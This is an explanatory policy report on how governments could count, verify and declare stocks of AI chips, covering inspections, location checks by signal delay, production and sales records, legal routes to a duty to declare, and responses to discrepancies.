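| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Mostly staff time, and software could do much of the reading | Companies can forge papers |
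| On-site count | High | Invasive | Travel and trained staff for every visit | Too labour-intensive for routine use |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during installation | Lower than for a visit | Somebody could fake the picture |
| Live video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than for a visit | Somebody could fake the picture |
| Short-notice return of chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Needs a reliable list of chips and their owners |
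| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Works only once chips are installed and connected |

The effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement of how well each method would work against smugglers, shell companies and state-backed buyers. Nobody has tested the six methods against each other.

Tracing documents is most useful as preparation for the other checks, because inspectors learn from it which serial numbers to expect. Before an on-site count, the operator sends the inspectors its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take photographs that record the time and place. They also need to test that the machines work, because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers. Inspectors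 should check people's identities too, because prosecutors allege that one defendant in that case posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Checking a working chip's secret key takes longer than reading its label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using labels for a first check and keys for confirmation. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports because BIS has too few staff. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency for fiscal 2027 would fully solve the shortage.

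Video reduces auditors' need to travel. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, much as the IAEA's sealed cameras film nuclear material. Each camera should be in view of another, which would record any tampering. On a live tour, an employee carries the camera while the auditor chooses which rack to open. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor should make requests the employee can't predict, such as to hold up a code the auditor has just sent.

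In a short-notice return, the inspector picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest US embassies and consulates, but an international body could use its own offices. A chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. The inspector still has to confirm that it isn't a different chip with a copied serial number. Owners would lose the use of the chip for a few days unless the inspector lent them a replacement.

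### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip to find out that many are missing. Suppose a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all *n* are in place is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

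The country in the earlier example had 32,500 chips on its books, of which 1,500, or 4.6%, were missing. These are the numbers of checks that give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip:

| Share missing | Chips missing from a list of 32,500 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1,500 | 64 |
| 1% | 325 | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 33 | About 3,000 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the list, so the same loss is harder to detect in a country with more chips. If 5,000 chips were missing from a list of 5 million, the share would be 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have a good chance of noticing. If 5,000 were missing from a list of 100,000, the share would be 5%, and they would need about 60.

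The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random from the whole list, that nobody can move or replace the chosen chips, and that every check is accurate. If the inspectors missed half the dummies they checked, they would need 129 checks instead of 64.

It also assumes that the checks are spread across the country. Suppose all 1,500 missing chips came from one of 20 data centres. Inspectors who picked one data centre at random and did all 64 checks there would have only a 5% chance of visiting the right one. Spreading 64 checks over 20 sites takes much more travel, so returns and remote checks would be especially useful.

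Returning 64 chips would be a small burden for a country with 32,500. Avellar and Grunewald note that operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year, and at that rate the country would replace roughly 146. Returning 3,000 would involve more than 9% of its chips. Inspectors who wanted to find very small losses would therefore need a less burdensome electronic check, with returns and visits for the chips that failed it.

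A sample of 3,000 chips would also pick up clerical errors. If clerks had mistyped 0.5% of the serial numbers, the checks would turn up about 15 errors even if every chip was in its rack.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A server at a known place, called a landmark, can work out how far away a chip could be. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. A signal in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond allows for at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip.

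If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. But a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong, or from Kuala Lumpur over a slow network. Only a quick reply can show that a chip is nearby, so the landmarks have to be close to the data centres.

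Honest operators' reply times also vary, so the inspector has to accept the slower replies. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 km to the possible error in a chip's location. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and measuring the delay from a base station at the site. In their simulations, this reduced the variation in honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km. They have not built the system, and it would work only for new chips designed to include it.

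The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments. Commercial smugglers would find it harder to extract a key, so the method is better suited to export controls than to a treaty between rival powers. A chip in a crate or storeroom can't respond, so inspectors would have to check it another way.

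### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has been developing software that estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the company reportedly planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips, and researchers had already demonstrated a basic version of the method on the H100. Nvidia's wider service for monitoring chips was optional. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the software and can remove it.

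The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that, at the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. If the software is compulsory, Nvidia has a reason to ask questions when a chip stops reporting. However, other governments would rely on readings from the American company that sells the chips.

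The US Congress may require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips, but it does not specify the technique. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion. The department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

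The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

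The Act would give the US government much better information about American chips abroad. It would do less for a system in which every country checks the others, because it covers exports but not chips that stay in the United States or chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Other countries would depend on the United States to share what it learned.

### Looking for chips that nobody declared

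Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA began to consider a much wider range of information about each state after inspections of declared facilities failed to reveal Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Chip inspectors would also have to look beyond the sites a country declares.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden chips as a separate task from checking declared ones. They argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Very accurate checks on declared chips therefore add little if the government could easily hide 50,000 others.

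The search can start at the factories. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. If the plants' records were complete, an international body could compare them with every country's declaration:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared by all countries

Suppose factories have made 10 million chips, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of 500,000, and all countries together declare 9.2 million. That leaves 300,000 chips unaccounted for, perhaps in transit or in a country that didn't declare them. The calculation doesn't show which country has them, and it works only if nearly every country takes part.

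A foundry's wafer orders give a rough idea of how many chips it made. One wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so 10,000 wafers would hold about 600,000. If 60% of those dies worked, the foundry would have 360,000 working dies, and if 80% did, it would have 480,000. To narrow this range, inspectors would need the plants' test results for each die.

Memory makers are separate companies from the foundry, so their records offer a second check on chip production. Suppose a chip model uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the memory makers sent the packaging plant 600,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. If the plant reports only 90,000 chips, it should be able to show the other 60,000 stacks in its storeroom or among its rejects. To falsify its production report, the plant would need the memory makers' help or a secret supply of memory.

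Sales records help show which country received the chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers and server builders, and letting international inspectors check samples. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through companies that kept records. This is plausible for American chips bought before an agreement, but the trail may end at a small reseller. A government that expected inspections could also have bought chips through companies with no obvious link to it.

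Baker and colleagues propose continuing these checks throughout a chip's life. Inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory to destruction, which would make it hard to gather a large number of chips at an undeclared site. As with the opening count, the main difficulty would be the chips already in use.

### Chips made in China

Foreign records are least useful for chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, manufactures them. If the buyer is also Chinese, the chip never crosses a border, and no foreign government has a record to compare with China's.

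Public estimates of this production differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. Kessler's figure was an official assessment and Bloomberg's figures were company plans, so neither source shows how many working chips left the factory.

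An Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's processing performance, so 600,000 of them equal about 480,000 H100s. If an outsider's estimate for a single year were wrong by 25%, the error would be 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 120 clusters of 1,000.

Imports offer some indirect evidence for checking a declaration. China has bought many of its chipmaking machines abroad, and outsiders can use the number and type of these machines to estimate how many wafers its plants could process. They can make a similar estimate from imports of high-bandwidth memory. Both methods become less reliable as Chinese companies make more of their own machines and memory or use up old stocks.

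Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Their example is extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. But China's SMIC makes Ascend chips without these machines, so tracking them would not rule out hidden production in China.

A dependable count would require inspectors or cameras inside the Chinese foundries and packaging plants. China would presumably want the same access to the plants that supply American companies, including TSMC's factories in Arizona. Without access to the Chinese plants, an outsider could estimate China's stock only as a range, which would widen every year as production continued.

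### Satellite images and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from the air. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have a big footprint, their own substations and a clear heat signature. Satellite images also show the transmission lines that supply them. Inspectors could visit any large site that a country hadn't declared, as well as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power.

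Smaller sites look much like other buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, and over 80% of data centre electricity went to non-AI work. A hidden group of 5,000 chips could therefore fit inside many ordinary data centres without making their power use unusual.

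Electricity gives only a rough count even when inspectors know that a building contains AI chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000 watts. Dividing a site's 60 MW by these figures gives 86,000 H100s or 60,000 B200s, but both answers are too high if the chips are running at full power, because servers and cooling also use electricity. The count also depends on how hard the chips are working and what else is in the building. These estimates use the overheads from the earlier section on need, 1.3 kW for each H100 with its share of the server, and 1.8 kW for each B200:

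| What the 60 MW site might contain | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at full power, using half the site's electricity, with an overhead of 1.4 | 16,500 | 16,500 |
| H100s at full power, using all the electricity, with an overhead of 1.2 | 38,500 | 38,500 |
| B200s at full power, using all the electricity, with an overhead of 1.2 | 27,800 | 63,000 |
| The same B200 site, but at 60% of full power | 46,300 | 105,000 |

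The highest estimate of computing power is more than six times the lowest. Inspectors could narrow this range by finding out which chip model the site uses and measuring how much power individual racks draw, but they would need to go inside to do this.

Power is better for testing whether a site could run all the chips declared there, as in the Super Micro case. It can also point to undeclared chips, since an operator that declares no chips at a site using 60 MW should be able to show what the electricity is used for. It can't reveal chips that are switched off.

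### People who know about hidden chips

Building and running a secret data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that an employee doesn't have to attract attention by asking for a meeting. Inspectors could also compare what different employees tell them. Governments could offer employees rewards and anonymity. They could also protect trade secrets by limiting the questions to possible violations.

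An AI project can have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built or maintained the data centres. But a government could involve far fewer people in a secret project and choose them for their loyalty. It could also replace some of them with AI systems as these get better at research and programming. A lack of reports therefore doesn't prove that a country has no hidden chips.

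The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people for information about chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines that BIS collects, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill then went to the House of Representatives. Such rewards might persuade a reseller's employee to come forward, since a fine on a $100 million deal could be large. They would probably be less persuasive to someone working on a government project, who might face prison or worse for speaking to foreigners.

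### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate these methods for clusters of different sizes. They also work out how long each cluster would take to complete 10²⁴ operations, the most that their proposed agreement would allow for training a model:

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the training limit | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 2 years |
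| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Production and sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
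| Watching the black market | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| Tracking through chip software | – | – | Somewhat useful |

These ratings are for checks by other countries. The times are based on each chip averaging about half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The earlier estimate of 29 days for 1,000 H100s was based on 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years.

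The largest clusters are the easiest to find, but they give other countries the least time to react. Scher and colleagues want all clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day of an agreement. A cluster of 100,000 could reach the training limit eight times in that day, so other countries would need to know its location beforehand. Clusters of 1,000 would come under monitoring by day 10, shortly before they could reach the limit.

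Some of the ratings for the smallest clusters seem too high. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a single technician could run, so there may be no whistleblower. Production and sales records may also not show where so few chips went after reaching a reseller. Scher and colleagues rate these records as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters this small, and they seem unlikely to be more useful to foreigners.

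One group of 16 chips is not much of a threat, since it needs two years to reach the limit. But 100 such groups working together without losing efficiency could reach it in about a week. Slow connections between them would make the run take longer, though Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could tolerate the delay. An outsider who can't find the small clusters should therefore at least try to estimate how many chips they contain in total, which again requires good production and sales records.

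### Are the methods ready?

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually develop six largely independent ways of verifying rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that monitor the chips' network traffic or power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use these three with fairly little preparation, but determined states could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a state could hide a site or divide its chips among many small ones.

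Harack, Trager and colleagues make stricter assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a second review, led by the University of Oxford's AI governance programme. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan includes special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides trust.

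The two reviews agree that the technical tools need years of development. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about what governments could learn from people in the meantime, though they say it is unclear how reliable this would be. Both reviews mainly address how to find out what chips are computing without revealing anyone's secrets, which is harder than counting the chips.

Inspectors who only want to confirm a country's declared stock of chips don't need to see any models or data. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin physical inspections and a registry with existing technology if governments gave inspectors access. Inspectors could soon have good evidence about declared chips, but their estimate of undeclared ones would remain rough for years, especially in China. That estimate would improve mainly as old chips wore out and monitored factories made their replacements.

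## Can states be required to declare, and what would make them agree?

International law does not currently require states to declare their AI chips. A treaty could require this, but only of the states that joined it. The UN Security Council could order every state to declare, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Countries that sell chips could also refuse to supply buyers that don't report. That would put strong pressure on most importers, very little on the United States, and a declining amount on China as it makes more of its own chips. A worldwide system therefore needs the consent of both the United States and China.

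### Where a duty to declare could come from

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, confirms that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. For the United States to consent, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress may then have to pass a law that makes companies report. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which Congress passed such a law in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote the detailed rules.

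Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is not a member of the United Nations and might be unable to join an agreement to declare chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The UN Security Council can impose requirements without each state's consent, because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It used this power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The resolution requires every state to account for related materials at home and control their export. But it does not require states to declare how much they hold. It only calls on them to report the steps they have taken, and more than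 180 have done so.

A similar resolution on chips could oblige each government to keep a national registry. The Council could go further and order declarations, as it did with Iraq in 1991. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the order applied to Iraq alone. Several governments complained in 2004 that 15 Council members were making law for the whole world, and they would probably make the same complaint about a resolution on chips.

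Supplier countries can set conditions on their exports without a vote. Since 1992, the exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally refused to sell reactors or nuclear fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover all its nuclear activities. They can also waive this condition, as they did for India in 2008. Countries that export chips could similarly require a buyer's government to declare national chip totals, in addition to the checks that US rules already require of foreign data centres.

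| Route | Reach over the United States | Reach over China | Reach over importing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Only if it joins | Only if it joins | Only those that join |
| Security Council resolution | Binding if it lets the resolution pass, but it could veto any penalty | The same | Binding, with sanctions possible |
| Suppliers' conditions | Very little, since American companies design most AI chips | Some, but falling | Strong while they depend on foreign chips |

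### Why supplier pressure weakens

Suppliers have influence partly because chips go out of date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that countries cannot rely on a stockpile for long and must keep buying. At the 1.6-fold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a new chip would perform about four times as well as one bought three years before. The paper concluded in September 2024 that supply controls needed the participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that this was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future.

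That forecast seems too certain given Huawei's production plans. Every chip that China makes reduces what its companies would lose if foreign suppliers cut them off. China could also sell chips to countries that don't want to report. A government that wanted the computing power of 20,000 H100s but refused to declare its stock could instead buy 25,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, about 4% of the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The buyer would have to adapt its software to the Huawei chips, and Chinese customers may take most of the output for now. But the chips would become a more attractive option as production grew.

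Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory may stay effective longer than controls on finished chips. But China can set conditions of its own. After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments were still working on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). China could therefore respond to a threat to withhold chips by threatening to withhold minerals.

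### What the proposals would require

Researchers have proposed several ways to make states or companies report chips. The one in the last row of the table is the simplest, because a government could add it to its existing export licences.

| Proposal | Who declares what | To whom | Above what size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | States list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips | A new technical body under a council led by the United States and China | Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
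| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip companies report transfers, and states show that they meet agreed safety standards | A registry and an international AI agency | State-of-the-art chips; only large quantities face import limits | No large imports until the state complies |
| Global compute supply registry | Manufacturers report output, specifications and sales | An international technical body | High-performance chips, by a benchmark still to be agreed | Fines, loss of export rights or a ban from markets |
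| Licence-based record-keeping | Sellers name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers | The exporting country's licensing agency | High-end AI chips, with no minimum order | Fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal. Each state would have 120 days to file its first list and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. For a shipment between two countries, both would agree on the route and the handover with the technical body. The body would know about the shipment before it left, so it would not have to compare two annual totals months later.

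The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as processing. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s have 1,410, so they would be over the limit even though they only match ten H100s in processing performance. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. These conditions would make leaving less dangerous for everyone else, but they could discourage governments from joining.

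The Secure Chips Agreement's registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each company that took over a chip would be responsible for it until the next one did, so the last recorded holder would be accountable if the chip disappeared. States that had lost access to large imports could regain it by meeting the standards later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes the global registry, would have inspectors compare the manufacturers' reports with factory logs, customs papers and the records of large buyers. Some of these audits would be unannounced. The registry could work without declarations from importing governments, but it would then be weak at finding chips transferred after the first sale.

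None of the four would require states to declare how many chips they will need. The closest is a separate plan in the same paper for production quotas, modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's limits on drug manufacture, which are based on projected legitimate use. Scher and colleagues would also let their council cap the world's yearly chip production, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth for approved uses. To set either limit, officials would have to estimate demand, with the difficulties described earlier, but they could estimate it for the whole world before arguing over each country's share.

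### What each side would gain and lose

Exporting governments want to know whether their controls work, but the companies that would supply the records want to keep their customers' names and orders private. Alphabet and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips and also design competing ones, so if a registry shared its entries, each could see what the other was buying. Industry has blocked this kind of scheme before. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

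The US government has a further reason to hesitate, because it leads in AI and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up that lead. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). A simple exchange of chip totals would require the United States to give up much less than a ban on large training runs would, but opponents could present it as the first step towards such a ban.

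Importing countries mainly want a dependable supply. The Secure Chips Agreement could offend large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because states with the technology would be judging those without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced the same complaint for decades. But a country that reports its chips honestly would not want a neighbour to attract data centres by not requiring reports.

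China sees the current export controls as aimed at it, and it would probably see a registry run by the United States and its allies the same way. The paper that proposes the Secure Chips Agreement expected the new AI agency to start without China because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger over the controls and American fear of espionage. It argued that China might still benefit, since the agreement would offer a way to loosen the controls. But without China, the agency could not compare Chinese records with anyone else's and would have no count of the chips China makes and keeps.

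A complete Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled chips. American prosecutors could use it to trace the sellers, and BIS could use it to tighten its rules. China would have good reason to leave those chips out unless the treaty barred other governments from using declarations in export-control cases. Such a clause would face opposition in Washington, where it would look like an amnesty for smugglers, but without it the opening count would be too low.

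Armed forces have the most obvious reason to refuse, because a list of military data centres would show a rival where to spy and, in a war, what to bomb. Scher and colleagues make this fear more concrete than most. Their draft permits attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, and they say that gathering chips at known sites makes them easier to disable.

Rival armed forces have exchanged such lists before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their declared strategic arms in a classified annex. But most missile silos were already visible to satellites, so neither side gave away much by listing them. A military cluster of 5,000 chips could be inside an ordinary office building, so its owner would lose more by revealing the address.

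### Which concessions might work?

Governments could begin by declaring national totals for each chip model, without sharing addresses or customers' names. As with rented chips, though, a total could reveal a dominant company's business. It would also do little to hide a military programme. If a rival estimates from sales records that a country has 450,000 chips, and the country declares 400,000 at civilian sites, the rival can guess that many of the other 50,000 are in military use.

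More detailed records could go to a neutral body, which would compare serial numbers in private and tell the two governments only about those that didn't match. The IAEA already promises to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would pass everything it received to the United States and China, so it would not be neutral in this sense. That might reassure those two countries, but India or France would in effect be telling them where its data centres are.

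A central database would also attract hackers. To reduce that risk, each government could keep its own list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry, a short code calculated from the entry and a secret random number. Nobody could work out the entry from the code. If inspectors later asked about one site, the government would show them that entry and its number, and they could check that the code matched. This would prevent the government from rewriting its list after a query, but it would not prove that the original list was complete.

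Exempting military sites might be acceptable in a system that only helps to enforce export controls, but it would be dangerous in one that limits training. Under the earlier 16-bit assumptions, even an exemption for 5,000 H100s would let a country reach the 10²⁴-operation limit about every six days. Scher and colleagues instead keep sensitive sites in the system but allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This is more promising if both sides trust the equipment.

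Access to chips in return for reporting is probably the best offer to make to importing countries. The draft agreement would normally allow sales between members but not to outsiders. Exporting countries under the drug treaty similarly respect limits that the Narcotics Control Board sets for governments that send no estimates. Importers have to believe the promise of access, and the reversals in American policy since the AI Diffusion Rule have made that difficult. A government that had opened its data centres to inspectors would want a firmer commitment than a licensing policy that BIS could quickly change.

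This offer would do much less for the United States and China. Each would mainly want to see the other's figures, so they would have to exchange declarations at the same time and in equal detail. Rivals have done this before. The naval powers listed their largest warships and tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, though a battleship was much harder to hide than a few thousand chips.

### What should follow a discrepancy?

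Most discrepancies will be mistakes, so the first response should be a private question to both governments. The exporter may be the one that got it wrong. After that, the response could become stronger in stages:

1. The two governments exchange invoices, delivery dates and serial numbers.
2. If the papers don't explain the gap, inspectors count the chips at the sites concerned.
3. If chips are still missing, exporters hold back the same number from new deliveries. A country that could not explain 1,500 missing chips would wait for its next 1,500.
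4. If the government refuses a count or will not investigate a large loss, exporters suspend all large shipments until it does.

A government that discovers and reports a theft should get better treatment than one that waits for inspectors to find it. Otherwise, officials would have a reason to cover up losses that smugglers had caused.

A hypothetical example shows why exporters shouldn't skip to the last stage. Suppose governments compare 1,000 pairs of trade records, and 20 of them conceal diversion. Honest mistakes produce a gap in 30% of the other 980, or 294 pairs. The smuggling cases suggest that many diversions leave no gap, so assume that only 10 of the 20 leave one. Of the 304 pairs with a gap, then, only about 3% involve diversion. If exchanging serial numbers clears 95% of the honest mistakes, about 15 remain alongside the 10 diversions. Cutting off supply at that point would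 still punish more innocent countries than guilty ones.

Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines than most treaties set. A state would have to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These deadlines suit a suspected training run, which could be over in hours, but they are too short for tracing a missing shipment that passed through three resellers. A treaty should therefore have a separate, slower procedure for trade records.

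Their draft has a more serious problem when the accused is the United States or China. Inspecting a suspected site, or finding that a state had broken the agreement, would need the consent of every council member. Those two countries would at first be the only members, so each could block either step against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A refusal would look suspicious, and the draft calls for both countries to keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. The accuser could also restrict trade, appeal to the Security Council (where the accused has a veto), or act alone. The draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, and the council would review them only afterwards.

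Iraq shows how badly a discrepancy can mislead. It had declared that its air force used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document put the number at 13,000. In January 2003, the UN's chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the other 6,500 bombs had to be considered unaccounted for. They could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. An American-led coalition invaded two months later, citing such gaps among other claims. American investigators then found only a small number of old chemical munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, though Iraq had not kept records that could prove it.

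A country that scrapped 6,500 chips without witnesses could be in a similar position. The accounts would rightly list the chips as missing, but a rival could treat them as a secret cluster. Before imposing a penalty, governments should look for positive evidence, such as a shipment to an undeclared site or a building with unexplained power use. They should also publish what they find, because an exporting country that wants to help its own companies could otherwise use a vague accusation to shut out a competitor.

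### Where official talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but the agenda American officials have described does not include chip declarations. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). InfoCom notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

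On 10 November, before a planned Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release and keeping humans in control of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. HeadTopics reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

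Outside experts expect modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that US-China relations allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even for an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel would probably also need technical staff.

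Chip declarations would need similar arrangements, so the channel could give both governments some practice. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual process in which the two countries first track chips at home and exchange limited data about them. Later, they would confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of their data centres each year. Other countries could then join using the same forms, and binding limits would come only after that. The first exchange could cover only sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, which each side can probably find from satellite images anyway.
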